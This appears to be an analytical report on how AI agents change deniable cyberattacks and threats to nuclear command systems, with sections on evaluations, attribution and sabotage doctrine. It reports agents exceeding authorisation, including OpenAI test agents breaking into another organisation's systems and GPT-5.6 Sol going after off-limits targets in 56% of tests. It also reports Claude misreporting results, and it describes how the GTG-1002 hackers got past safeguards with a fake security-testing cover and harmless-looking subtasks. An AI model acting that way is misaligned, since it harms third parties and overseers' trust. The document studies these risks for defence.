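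China and the United States disagree about how strong China is, and this could matter most when one spies on the other. Chinese experts think China is weaker than the United States and that its smaller nuclear arsenal could not disarm the Americans. They assume American officials know this, so they may not expect Chinese spying in American nuclear networks to cause much alarm. But American officials see China as an aggressive and capable opponent, and would take the same spying as a grave threat. China may treat any intrusion in its own nuclear systems as an American attempt to disable them, because the United States has talked publicly about sabotaging missiles before launch.

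Neither government can easily reassure the other. American experts want China to admit that it has offensive cyber capabilities before a serious discussion, whereas Chinese experts want trust first and regard requests for such details as another form of spying. The paper uses public information and gives no probabilities, so its authors' agreement shows that informed people in both countries find these situations plausible, but is little evidence of how often they would end in war.

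### Reasons to expect restraint

Sceptics can point out that responses to past cyberattacks have mostly been mild. Schneider also cites studies of conventional wars and wargames that found no link between cyber operations and more violent crises. Perkovich and colleagues accept that secrecy may help, because the public can't demand revenge for an intrusion it doesn't know about.

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve far more missiles. An officer who knows that hackers can forge data has one more reason to doubt an alarm.

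This is strong evidence against a launch caused by a false report of missiles, but weaker evidence against the mistakes that worry Acton. Petrov could wait a few minutes and see that no missiles arrived, but officials who find a foreign intruder in their command network have no such test. The intruder is real, and distrusting their equipment would make them more worried about the intrusion.

Some of the scholars Schneider cites argue that sharing systems may even make crises more stable. An attacker who knows that a satellite carries nuclear orders has a reason to leave it alone, so a state might protect its conventional communications by putting nuclear ones on the same satellite. But this works only if the attacker knows about the nuclear role and cares more about it than about winning the battle. Acton points out that the United States, Russia and China were all developing plans for conventional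 war that included attacks on shared command systems, which suggests that the nuclear role did not restrain their planners much.

In *Are dual-capable weapon systems destabilizing?*, a brief for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, Kroenig and Massa say they think it is bad logic to suppose that a state would use its nuclear weapons for fear of losing them. They think weapons with both nuclear and conventional roles may strengthen deterrence, and observe that states have often used such weapons in conventional wars without causing nuclear escalation. American B-52 bombers, for instance, dropped conventional bombs on Vietnam and Iraq.

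Vietnam and Iraq had no nuclear weapons to lose, so those wars are a poor test. More recent cases are better. Ukrainian drones damaged a Russian early-warning radar in May 2024 and destroyed several bombers capable of carrying nuclear weapons in June 2025, and Russia did not use nuclear weapons. But Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so Russia had little reason to see the loss of the radar as the start of a Ukrainian nuclear strike. In May 2025 Indian missiles hit an air base in Rawalpindi, near the headquarters of the organisation that looks after Pakistan's nuclear weapons. The two countries agreed to a ceasefire the same day. The fact that nobody used nuclear weapons supports the sceptics, but fear of them may have helped to stop the fighting, as Acton's side of the argument would have it.

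These drone and missile attacks did visible damage, and Russia and Pakistan knew who had launched them. By contrast, a country that found signs of an intrusion in its command system would have to work out who the intruder was, what they wanted, and whether they were still there.

### Why the evidence can't settle the argument

No cyberattack is publicly confirmed to have disabled a nuclear command system during a crisis, and Schneider and colleagues point out that there is no large collection of lesser cases to study. Buchanan and Cunningham wrote in 2020 that the United States and China had not had a military crisis since both developed offensive cyber capabilities in the mid-2000s. Most evidence of restraint therefore comes from disputes with much lower stakes or from experiments, often with American participants.

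Even a handful of real cases would leave room for disagreement about how dangerous such intrusions are. If finding an intruder in a nuclear command system during a severe crisis led to nuclear war one time in fifty, an appalling risk, there would still be an 82% chance that ten such crises would pass without a war. Sceptics could point to the ten peaceful outcomes, and people worried about escalation could reply that ten was too few to judge by.

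The evidence that would best show whether a cyber intrusion could set off a nuclear war is also the least likely to become public. If a government found an intruder in its nuclear command system and stayed calm, that would strongly support the sceptics, but the government would have good reason to keep the discovery secret. It would have even more reason to do so if it had panicked and come close to launching.

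## How does automation change deniable cyberattacks?

Skilled people did most of the work behind Stuxnet, NotPetya and the blackouts in Ukraine, and investigators usually trace such attacks partly through the attackers' habits and mistakes. AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little or no human direction, can now do much of the work of breaking into a network. This makes attacks cheaper and gives investigators fewer human habits to study. But defenders can use the same agents to find weaknesses in their own networks, and an agent can leave a fuller record of its instructions than a human hacker would.

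### The GTG-1002 campaign

In September 2025 the American company Anthropic noticed hackers using its AI model, Claude, to break into other organisations' networks. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the hackers belonged to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which the company called GTG-1002. They went after about 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

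The hackers chose the targets and told Claude they worked for security firms and were testing defences. Their software split each attack into small jobs that looked harmless on their own. Claude mapped the networks, found weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, tried stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data by how useful it might be. People approved the move from exploring a network to breaking in, the use of stolen passwords, and the final choice of what to take. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes.

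Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80–90% of the tactical work, citing a request rate that at times stayed at several per second. That pace is good evidence that software was sending the requests, but it can't establish an exact share, and PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign* described scepticism about the figure among security specialists. The share also depends on what one counts, since people supplied only 10–20% of the effort but made the important decisions. Their sponsor could therefore hardly blame the software for the theft.

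Claude claimed to have passwords that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the hackers had to check its results. A year later, a Google researcher said there was still no evidence of hacking without any human involvement, according to iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group*.

### What AI agents can do in tests

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests what AI agents can do without human help. It built a simulated company network and estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the 32-step attack on it. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, was the first model to finish the attack. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model averaged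 16.

The network was an easy target because it had no active defenders, and the model started with access and faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own, but couldn't say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished the same attack in 6 of 10 attempts. That version was also the first model to complete a second simulation, designed around industrial equipment. In February, AISI had estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. The newest models beat that trend and did so well on the longest tasks that AISI could no longer measure their limits properly.

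AISI then built a much harder network called Zero Energy, with help from the American security company SpecterOps. It had stronger protections and no planted way in. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design and found no complete route to the target, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. AISI had expected no public model to solve it in 2026, but on 1 December it announced in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that two OpenAI models had done so.

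| Reported in 2026 | Model | Simulated network | Complete successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | 32-step company network | 3 of 10 |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 32-step company network | 3 of 10 |
| May | Newer Mythos Preview | 32-step company network | 6 of 10 |
| May | Newer Mythos Preview | Network with industrial equipment | 3 of 10 |
| December | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
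| December | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

The median run of GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168. But Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) lists reasons for caution. AISI had switched off the safeguards meant to make the models refuse such requests in public use. A set-up mistake let the models reach protected parts of the network sooner than AISI intended. The network was small and had some automatic protection, but nobody was monitoring it. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy technology chief, said the result did not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, though he thought the newest models could probably break into some British ones.

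OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra its highest cyber risk rating, Critical (*Path to Astra*, 2026). A model reaches this level if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and build working exploits for them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. In expert-led tests, Astra broke out of a web browser's protected area and ran commands on the computer. It also combined several operating system flaws to give an ordinary user's account full control.

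The security company Irregular, which worked with OpenAI on its own tests, was more cautious about the model's ability to attack the best-protected systems. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra solved none in the hardest category, and Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. Irregular's and OpenAI's accounts can both be right, because OpenAI's threshold requires success against many hardened systems, which need not include the hardest.

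### What repeated attempts achieve

Suppose an agent succeeds in 3 of 10 attempts, as in AISI's April test. If failures cost nothing and each attempt is independent, an attacker who tries seven times has a good chance of succeeding at least once:

1 − 0.7^7 ≈ 92%

Now suppose that half of the failures alert the defenders, who then shut the attacker out. Each attempt has a 30% chance of success, a 35% chance of failing unnoticed and a 35% chance of exposing the attacker. The attacker can keep trying after unnoticed failures, so the chance that success comes before exposure is

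0.30 / (0.30 + 0.35) ≈ 46%

Making attempts cheaper can't raise this figure. As the table shows, the attacker needs either a better chance of success on each attempt or a lower chance of being noticed when an attempt fails.

| Chance of success per attempt | One failure in ten exposes the attacker | Half of failures do | Every failure does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 53% | 18% | 10% |
| 30% | 81% | 46% | 30% |
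| 60% | 94% | 75% | 60% |

Recent models have improved much more at breaking in than at hiding. In Irregular's tests of separate skills, GPT-6 Astra succeeded at evasion 52% of the time, compared with 51% for its predecessor. On longer simulated operations, its average success rate was 59%, up from its predecessor's 27%. The evasion score doesn't measure how often a real security team would notice an attack, but it suggests that newer models have gained little in evasion, the skill a deniable attack most needs.

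Scale helps much more if the attacker doesn't care which target it hits. An attacker who tries once at each of ten companies, with the same odds, has a 97% chance of getting into at least one, but only about a 1% chance that none of the ten notices a failed attempt. A criminal may accept those odds. A state that wants to sabotage one particular pipeline without getting caught gains much less, because the other nine companies' networks are no use to it and ten victims may give investigators more evidence to compare.

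A campaign in October 2026 followed this pattern. A group linked to China, which the security company CrowdStrike calls Vapor Panda, used an AI hacking tool called ARTEX against more than 200 organisations in under a fortnight. CrowdStrike confirmed activity inside the networks of nine, or fewer than one in twenty, iTnews reported. This rate cannot be compared with AISI's, because AISI's models started with access to the network. Real attempts are also less independent than those in the example, because an agent that lacks some piece of knowledge may fail for the same reason seven times in a row.

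### What defenders gain

Defenders who attack their own networks can fail repeatedly without penalty because they don't need to hide. They can let an agent run for days, and they often have the program's source code. The 92% in the example is therefore a better guide to a defender's chance of finding a weakness than to an attacker's chance of using one.

Seven teams built AI systems to find and repair flaws that the organisers had planted in software, in a contest that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, finished in August 2025. The systems found 54 of the 70 flaws (77%, up from 37% in the previous year's round) and patched 43, at $152 per fix, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Cyber Challenge Winners Revealed in DARPA's $4M Cybersecurity Showdown*. DARPA also planned to publish the systems for anyone to use.

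Agents have also found problems in systems that people use. AISI spent two weeks using several AI models to search a test copy of its own research platform and fixed several real problems. One, which nobody had noticed before, allowed an intruder to impersonate other users. Ordinary safeguards often block legitimate security work as well, so OpenAI gives vetted defenders a version of GPT-5.6 Sol that refuses fewer requests, as Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* reported.

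Faster repair is bad for a state that stockpiles exploits for a war that may be years away. At the 5% monthly chance of repair used earlier, an exploit has a 29% chance of still working after two years. If AI doubles the monthly chance of repair to 10%, that falls to 8%. The state can use AI to find replacements, but each new intrusion gives the defender another chance to discover an intrusion.

Defenders gain the advantage only if they fix the flaws they find. Even in DARPA's contest, teams using software built for the purpose failed to patch a fifth of the flaws they found. The NCSC now wants organisations to deal with weaknesses in exposed systems within hours, and to take old systems offline if they can't be patched or monitored, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*. Many organisations work far more slowly; a factory,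 for example, can't restart its machines every time a supplier releases an update.

*Tipping the Scales* (2025), a report from the Center for a New American Security, an American think tank, also warns that defenders may not be able to afford the best models if they become expensive to run, because a defender has to cover a whole network while an attacker can spend heavily on one part of it. At current prices this looks like the smaller problem. Checking a thousand networks the size of AISI's at $168 each would cost $168,000, which a large company can pay more easily than it can repair everything the checks find.

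Defenders can also see much of what today's attacking agents do. *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that a Chinese state-aligned group that Microsoft calls Storm-0940 used ARTEX to make more than 151,000 failed attempts to log in to Microsoft accounts, at up to 2,900 a minute. The NCSC says such tools "trade stealth for speed", though it expects that developers may build quieter ones. But Storm-0940 went from choosing a target to holding powerful access rights in under three hours, so a security team that reads the warnings the next morning may be too late to stop the attack, even though it will have a good record of it.

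### Tracing an attack by an agent

An AI agent can work without a lunch break and write fluent Russian, so it leaves fewer of the clues that exposed Chinese officers and North Korean hackers in earlier cases. It can also assemble an attack from common tools, as the agent used by GTG-1002 did, so its code need not resemble its sponsor's earlier code.

Shared AI tools make it even harder to tell who carried out an attack. A programmer using the name Autumn-27 published ARTEX for free in July 2026 and withdrew it in October, but by then copies had spread widely. In November Microsoft named six groups linked to China or North Korea that were using it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese, North Korean Hackers Adopt ARTEX AI Offensive Framework* reported more than 130 variants and noted that the tool lets criminals with few resources run complicated attacks. Finding ARTEX on a damaged computer is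 therefore weak evidence of who put it there.

In the earlier example of the burnt-out pumps, finding a piece of state A's code raised suspicion of A from 60% to 86%. If AI gave many gangs and small states the necessary skill, investigators might think there was a 40% chance that one of them did it. Suspicion of A would then start at 36%, and finding A's own code would raise it only to 69%. An intercepted call between A's officials would still bring it to 96%. Automation therefore weakens evidence from code much more than evidence from spies and tapped phones.

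The list of suspects may not grow as much for physical sabotage, because an attacker who breaks into a pipeline company still has to know how to burn out its particular pumps. AI may help with both steps, but the results of AISI's industrial simulation are not enough to show that a gang could now build something like Stuxnet.

Investigators have still been able to distinguish between users of the same tool. CrowdStrike found that a person instructed Vapor Panda's agents in Mandarin and ran them mainly on models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. CrowdStrike attributed a separate ARTEX campaign against South Korean financial institutions to someone in China who was probably acting alone. But hackers from another country could fake both the language and the choice of model.

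Governments have been more cautious. After AI-assisted attacks on the European Commission and Britain's welfare department, Canada announced in late November 2026 that it had found similar activity in its own networks, but it did not name the attackers or link the three cases (WXXI News, *Canadian government detects suspected AI-assisted cyberattack*, 2026).

### Who keeps the records

An attacker who uses a company's AI model over the internet leaves that company a record of the requests. Anthropic could see GTG-1002's false cover story, its targets and the moments when a person gave approval, which investigators normally have to reconstruct from traces on the victims' machines. It banned the accounts and warned affected organisations. Such records may not show which government, if any, gave the orders. Anthropic called GTG-1002 state-sponsored without publishing how it knew, and MITRE,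 an American non-profit organisation that catalogues hacking campaigns, says only that the group had a "likely China nexus".

To avoid leaving such a record, hackers can use an open-weight model, which anyone can download, change and run on private computers. The developer can't monitor or withdraw it, and users can remove its safeguards. But open-weight models are less capable than the leading closed ones. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched leading closed models from four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

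AISI trusts the four-month figure more, because it comes from 70 short tasks and the seven-month figure from a few simulated networks. It also warns that its results don't predict when open models will match the jump that Mythos Preview made. According to Diario TI, Haigh estimates that in 2027 open-weight models will become able to do what the Astra models did to Zero Energy. Until then, defenders with access to the best closed models have a head start of some months, and an attacker who wants privacy has to use an older generation of tools.

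Countries with strong AI companies can avoid part of this trade-off. Their intelligence services could use a domestic company's best model and rely on the company not to share its records with foreigners. The United States and China are best placed to do this. A smaller state has to choose between a foreign company that might expose it and an open model that is cheaper but probably worse. AISI estimated that a full run on its 32-step network cost about $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open model, and about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.6, but DeepSeek V4-Pro got much less far.

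### Blaming the agent

A government caught inside a foreign network could always say that its spies broke something by accident. It can now also say that its AI agent exceeded its instructions. This excuse became easier to believe in 2026, because agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill broke into another organisation's systems without authorisation.

OpenAI later tested how often its models would do something similar by giving them extremely hard tasks and leaving tempting targets in the surrounding security systems. With its production safeguards off, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get into those targets in 56% of tests, while GPT-6 Astra never did. An agent could therefore exceed its orders, but the likelihood depends on the model and the limits its owner sets.

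Damage caused by an AI agent would leave much the same traces whether the agent had followed orders or ignored them. To tell the difference, the victim would need the agent's instructions and a log of its actions. A company that has made an honest mistake can hand these over, but an intelligence service would have to reveal an entire operation to clear itself, and the victim might still suspect it of editing the log. Without these records, the victim can only consider whether the damage suited the accused government and whether that government reported the accident before anyone complained.

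The excuse also depends on how closely people supervised the agent. It would not have worked for GTG-1002, whose operators approved each important step. A government could preserve the excuse by giving an agent a broad goal and requiring no approvals, but it would run the same risk as a leader who gives vague orders to a covert unit.

A state that denies intending a cyberattack can still be responsible for it. Under the articles on state responsibility that the UN's International Law Commission adopted in 2001, a state is responsible for its officials' conduct even when they exceed their instructions. The articles don't mention AI agents, but it would be strange if a government could avoid responsibility by giving an official's job to software. Responsibility is harder to assign when private groups are involved. If a gang removes the safeguards from an open model and its agent shuts down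 a power station, the victim would have reason to blame the gang, the state that sheltered it and perhaps the model's developer, even though the gang might not have intended the shutdown.

Victims may still respond more mildly to an accident, which may be one reason NotPetya drew such a light punishment. Their response would depend heavily on whether the attack stopped. *Tipping the Scales* warns that attacks running from start to finish at machine speed could make it harder for people to calm a conflict. If a government says its agent acted alone, the victim will expect it to switch the agent off. The government may be unable to do so if the agent is running on the victim's own machines and the victim has cut their connection to the outside world to protect itself.

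## How does AI change the threat to nuclear forces?

AI makes it easier to find weaknesses in an enemy's nuclear systems, but it does much less to solve the problems that make a disarming cyberattack risky. An attacker would still have to reach computers with no outside connection and would still have no safe way to test the plan. Fear of AI may be more dangerous than such an attack, because it gives nuclear states a reason to build more weapons, rush AI into their own command systems, or let a machine launch weapons if their leaders can't.

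### What AI could supply to an attacker

AI helps attackers most with finding flaws. Most known cyber operations have had little strategic effect. Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, argues that the main limit has been a shortage of experts, which he expects AI to ease.

In the earlier example, an attack depends on 20 exploits, each with a 5% chance of closing in any month, so each lasts 20 months on average. If the attacker takes six months to notice a loss and find a replacement, each exploit is ready 20 / (20 + 6), or 77%, of the time. The chance that all 20 are ready at once is 0.77^20, or about 0.5%. The table shows how this chance changes if AI speeds up replacement, and if the defender uses AI to close flaws twice as fast.

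| Time to notice and replace a lost exploit | 5% chance of closing each month | 10% chance of closing each month |
|---|---|---|
| Six months | 0.5% | Practically zero |
| One month | 38% | 15% |
| One week | 80% | 63% |

Replacing exploits faster helps the attacker a great deal, even against a faster defender. But to notice that an exploit has stopped working, the attacker has to keep returning to some of the best-protected networks in the world. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, discussed this problem on the 80,000 Hours podcast in November 2025. Winter-Levy said that lasting access to a nuclear network risks discovery, which could lead to escalation. The two had written an article in Foreign Affairs on whether AI would end mutual assured destruction, the condition in which neither side can attack without suffering devastating retaliation.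 They think it probably won't.

AI agents can also map a network quickly, as GTG-1002's agents did, but only the parts they can reach. Oscar Delaney points out in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that a state can air-gap its nuclear command system, which means keeping it disconnected from outside networks. Stuxnet got past such a gap, but its makers had to plan everything in advance. AI might let malicious code adapt once it was inside, without instructions from the attacker. But the most capable models need far more computing power than a decades-old military computer has, so the attacker would have to use a much simpler model.

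Attacking every part of a command system at once used to require many skilled teams, and copies of an AI agent could replace most of them. Some parts would still be out of reach. Lalwani noted that some command bunkers lie about 700 metres underground, and no software can stop a British submarine captain from opening the prime minister's letter of instructions. Winter-Levy suggested that hacking might delay the enemy's response while the attacker hunts for submarines and missile launchers.

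AI helps an attacker least with knowing beforehand that the attack will work. An attacker who wants to be 95% sure that a method succeeds at least 99.9% of the time needs about 3,000 rehearsals without a failure, because 0.999^3000 is about 5%. AI agents could run those rehearsals on a replica fairly cheaply. But if there is a one in ten chance that the replica differs from the real system in a way that would ruin the attack, no number of rehearsals can raise the attacker's confidence above 90%. Only better intelligence about the real system can do that. Lalwani asked what a president would do if told that an AI system had located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. The president might not believe it and could not test the claim without starting a war.

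In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, RAND's Jim Mitre (2025) imagines a company announcing a model that can do the work of a million programmers, each as good as the best 1% of people. He warns that such a model might produce a "wonder weapon", such as a "splendid first cyber strike". In written testimony to the US Senate, he described this as a strike that completely disables the enemy's ability to retaliate with a cyberattack. The victim would still have its nuclear weapons. A million programmers could replace lost exploits almost at once, but they would all be rehearsing on the same replica of the target's systems.

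### Finding the weapons instead

AI could also threaten nuclear forces without hacking them, by helping an attacker find them. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) lists several "superweapons" that advanced AI might make possible. Some could overwhelm a rival while leaving its nuclear deterrent intact, such as a cyberweapon that suddenly destroys a country's infrastructure. Others could undermine the deterrent itself, by revealing submarines and mobile launchers or by making missile defences good enough to stop the missiles that survived a first strike.

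Submarines would be the hardest to find. Winter-Levy described how AI might combine sonar, the magnetic disturbance from a steel hull, and satellite radar images of faint wakes on the surface. But seawater blocks radar almost completely, the oceans are getting noisier, and the attacker would have to search tens of millions of square miles. Modern nuclear submarines are so quiet that they have occasionally collided with each other. A defender could also play submarine recordings underwater as decoys. Tom Stefanick, whose research Winter-Levy cited, expects missile submarines to remain reliable for retaliation for at least 20 years.

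Road-mobile missiles look more vulnerable because AI is good at the kind of pattern recognition needed to find a truck in many satellite images. China parades its launchers through Beijing, which gives analysts plenty of pictures to train software on. But states have cheap countermeasures that don't require advanced AI, such as hanging netting over roads, building dummy launchers or driving the real ones faster.

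AI could help a country find and destroy most of an enemy's nuclear weapons, but not all of them. Nuclear strategists have long disagreed about whether that would be useful. Many academics think that even a tenth of the Russian or Chinese arsenal would do unacceptable damage, so getting better at destroying these arsenals is pointless and alarms the other side. Supporters of "damage limitation", which has long been US government policy, think that losing twenty cities is much worse than losing two. If they are right, AI that lets a country destroy 95% of an arsenal instead of 90% is worth having.

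China can respond by building more weapons, however. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, estimate that it has roughly 600 warheads and is heading for around 1,500 by 2035. If AI raised the share that a first strike could destroy from 90% to 95%, the number surviving out of 600 would fall from 60 to 30. With 1,500 warheads, 75 would survive the more effective strike, which is more than the 60 that would have survived from the smaller arsenal without AI.

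The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, expects a wide AI lead to overcome this response. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026), its paper on the subject, argues that AI-assisted research could cut the cost of military hardware tenfold by the mid-2030s, so that the leading country could quickly build what it needed for a first strike while its rivals struggled to keep up. Cost is one of today's obstacles. Winter-Levy mentioned a proposed American missile defence system that might cost $3.5 trillion over 20 years and stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's. At a tenth of the price it would be affordable. But a rival's cheapest countermeasures, such as decoys, need little technology and would still cost much less than interceptors.

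Winter-Levy sees danger whenever AI progress turns into military advantage faster than other states can adapt. Factories, interceptors and underwater sensors take years to build, and rivals can watch the work. But they couldn't see a sudden improvement in the software the United States uses to analyze intelligence it already collects. China might not know that its launchers had become easier to find, or might wrongly believe that they had.

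That second mistake could do damage on its own. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that both AI's progress and states' beliefs about that progress affect the risks they will take in bringing AI into nuclear forces. A government that feared for its launchers might scatter them more widely or authorize commanders in advance to fire them, which Winter-Levy thinks would make accidents more likely.

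### Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI

Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, expect states to act before they know whether a rival's AI can do all this. They worry most about superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly every intellectual task. They predict that rivals would sabotage any state's aggressive bid for dominance through AI, and that the expectation of sabotage would deter states from making such bids. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes the situation between the leading powers.

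Hendrycks and colleagues set out a ladder of increasingly severe actions:

1. Spies collect information about the project.
2. Insiders or hackers secretly tamper with the training of the AI, so that the finished model disappoints.
3. Open cyberattacks disable the data centre's cooling or power supply.
4. Missiles or other weapons destroy the data centre.
5. The conflict spreads to targets that have nothing to do with AI.

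The second step, covert sabotage, resembles Stuxnet and is the easiest to deny. Training a large model gives unpredictable results even when nobody interferes, so a company whose model turned out badly might blame its own engineers. But a victim that never notices the sabotage won't be deterred from trying again. Hendrycks and colleagues want each side's readiness to sabotage to be common knowledge, which doesn't require revealing any particular method. Even so, a government that takes the threat seriously will look for the weaknesses that saboteurs rely on, so MAIM runs into the cyber commitment problem that Gartzke and Lindsay described.

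The attacker must also know when to act. An August 2025 article in AI Frontiers argues that MAIM depends on states observing each other's progress, which is harder than its proponents acknowledge. Delaney adds that no single event marks when an AI project becomes intolerable. A country could add computing power a little at a time and never give its rival a clear reason to strike. But he also says that vague limits can deter. Russia doesn't know exactly which intrusion into NATO airspace would lead the alliance to shoot down an aircraft, and is probably more careful as a result.

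*Against racing to AGI* (2025) raises the more serious objection that if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, the threat would rest entirely on missiles, which would be dangerously unstable. This could happen, because AI is making defenders better at finding flaws. A Chinese missile heading for an American data centre might also be hard to distinguish from one carrying a nuclear warhead.

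Delaney puts rough numbers on the theory, with the United States in the lead and China as the saboteur. He thinks there is a 70% chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States builds superintelligence alone. If so, he gives a 60% chance that China's attacks will delay American AI by at least six months, and if that happens, a 60% chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war:

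0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 25%

The result would fall to 15% if all three guesses were ten percentage points too high, and rise to 39% if they were ten points too low. Delaney doubts the first step partly because even superintelligence might struggle to neutralise China's nuclear weapons. The better nuclear deterrence holds up against AI, and the more Chinese leaders trust it, the less reason they have to attack American data centres.

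Frelinger and Mueller (2026), researchers at RAND, propose almost the opposite policy in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They want to discourage conflict by making the AI industry more resilient, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues want formal understandings that nobody will fortify data centres. Both proposals draw on the Cold War, when the superpowers agreed to limit missile defences, which left their cities vulnerable, but worked hard to protect their weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues in effect treat data centres more like the cities, and Frelinger and Mueller treat them more like the weapons.

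### AI in warning and command systems

Nuclear states are also beginning to use AI in their own forces. Scharre and Depp (2026) told War on the Rocks that AI in nuclear operations at the Pentagon is "clearly taking a back seat" to its use in planning, intelligence analysis and office work. They said work continues on using AI to protect nuclear command networks from hackers.

Other projects concern early warning. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit has announced plans for software to combine satellite, radar and other intelligence and find connections that analysts might miss. In 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing a program for the US Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to judge whether it is a missile. Neither project would give AI any authority over a launch. Beyond command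 systems, AI already supports intelligence analysis, cyber operations, targeting and advice to decision-makers, according to Isabelle Williams in *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, published by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American organisation that works to reduce nuclear dangers.

Official policy allows AI in nuclear command and control. In its 2022 nuclear policy review, the United States promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out the president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Chris McGuire, who proposed such a commitment while working at the White House, says in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* that people often misremember it as a ban on AI in nuclear command and control, a reading he calls "profoundly wrong". He thinks AI will greatly improve early warning. Britain and France made similar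 commitments, and in November 2024 China and the United States issued a shorter joint statement that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

AI software that spots unusual readings could help nuclear crews considerably by telling them that a sensor has failed before anyone mistakes the fault for an attack. A quick and reliable diagnosis would have helped in 2010, when a loose circuit card cut off communication with fifty American missiles, and would help far more during a war.

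But an enemy could interfere with this software without breaking into the warning network. Engineers train it on data about foreign missiles, much of which comes from watching foreign tests. Winter-Levy pointed out that a rival that expects to be watched can change its tests to mislead software that learns from them. He was talking about missile defence, but the same trick should work against warning systems. Nobody has data from a real nuclear attack, so engineers can't check how the software would perform in one.

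Using one AI model to interpret every sensor could also undo the protection that comes from having separate sensors. Suppose that satellites and radars each give a false alarm once in every thousand checks, for unrelated reasons, so both are wrong together only once in a million checks. An AI model then interprets the readings from both and cuts each sensor's own false alarms tenfold, but a flaw in the model makes it report a false attack from both at once in one check out of 10,000. Joint false alarms become about a hundred times more common than before, although each sensor looks much more accurate. An enemy who discovered the flaw could trigger it on purpose.

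People can catch some of a warning system's mistakes, as Stanislav Petrov did in 1983 when Soviet satellites falsely reported a missile attack. Schwartz and Horowitz worry that automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer too much, might lead an officer in Petrov's position to accept the alarm. How much this matters depends on how far people's vigilance falls. If a system gives ten false alarms a decade and officers catch 99% of them, 0.1 get through on average. If AI reduces the false alarms to one a decade, fewer get through as long as officers catch more than 90%. That may be difficult for officers who see one alarm in ten years from a system that is almost always right.

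AI's effect on decision time is uncertain. Software that saves five minutes of analysis could give the president five more minutes to think. But governments may use up the saved time, for example by planning to launch before the enemy's missiles land. NTI warns that AI could shorten decision times until people have to rely on it to keep up. A president who approves a launch based on an AI's summary still makes the decision, but may have no independent understanding of what is happening.

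The United States used AI to analyse intelligence and identify possible targets in its 2026 war against Iran, which greatly shortened the process. On 28 February a strike hit an elementary school in the Iranian city of Minab and killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. Agahi uses this example from conventional war to show the danger of acting on assessments without properly checking the intelligence behind them. The same danger applies to nuclear warning even if the software made no mistake in this case, because faster targeting leaves people less time to notice errors, whether human or software.

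An AI that protects a command network by inspecting and repairing it needs access to the whole network, so an intruder who corrupted the AI would gain the same access. The SolarWinds hackers reached many American agencies in a similar way.

### Automatic launch

A state that fears losing its leaders or communications could also automate the decision to launch. The Soviet Union came closest to this with Perimeter, although its officers kept the final decision. Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin have argued that the United States needs a "dead hand" because new weapons such as hypersonic missiles leave a president too little time to respond. In theory, an automated system would remove the incentive to attack the command system, since retaliation would no longer depend on it.

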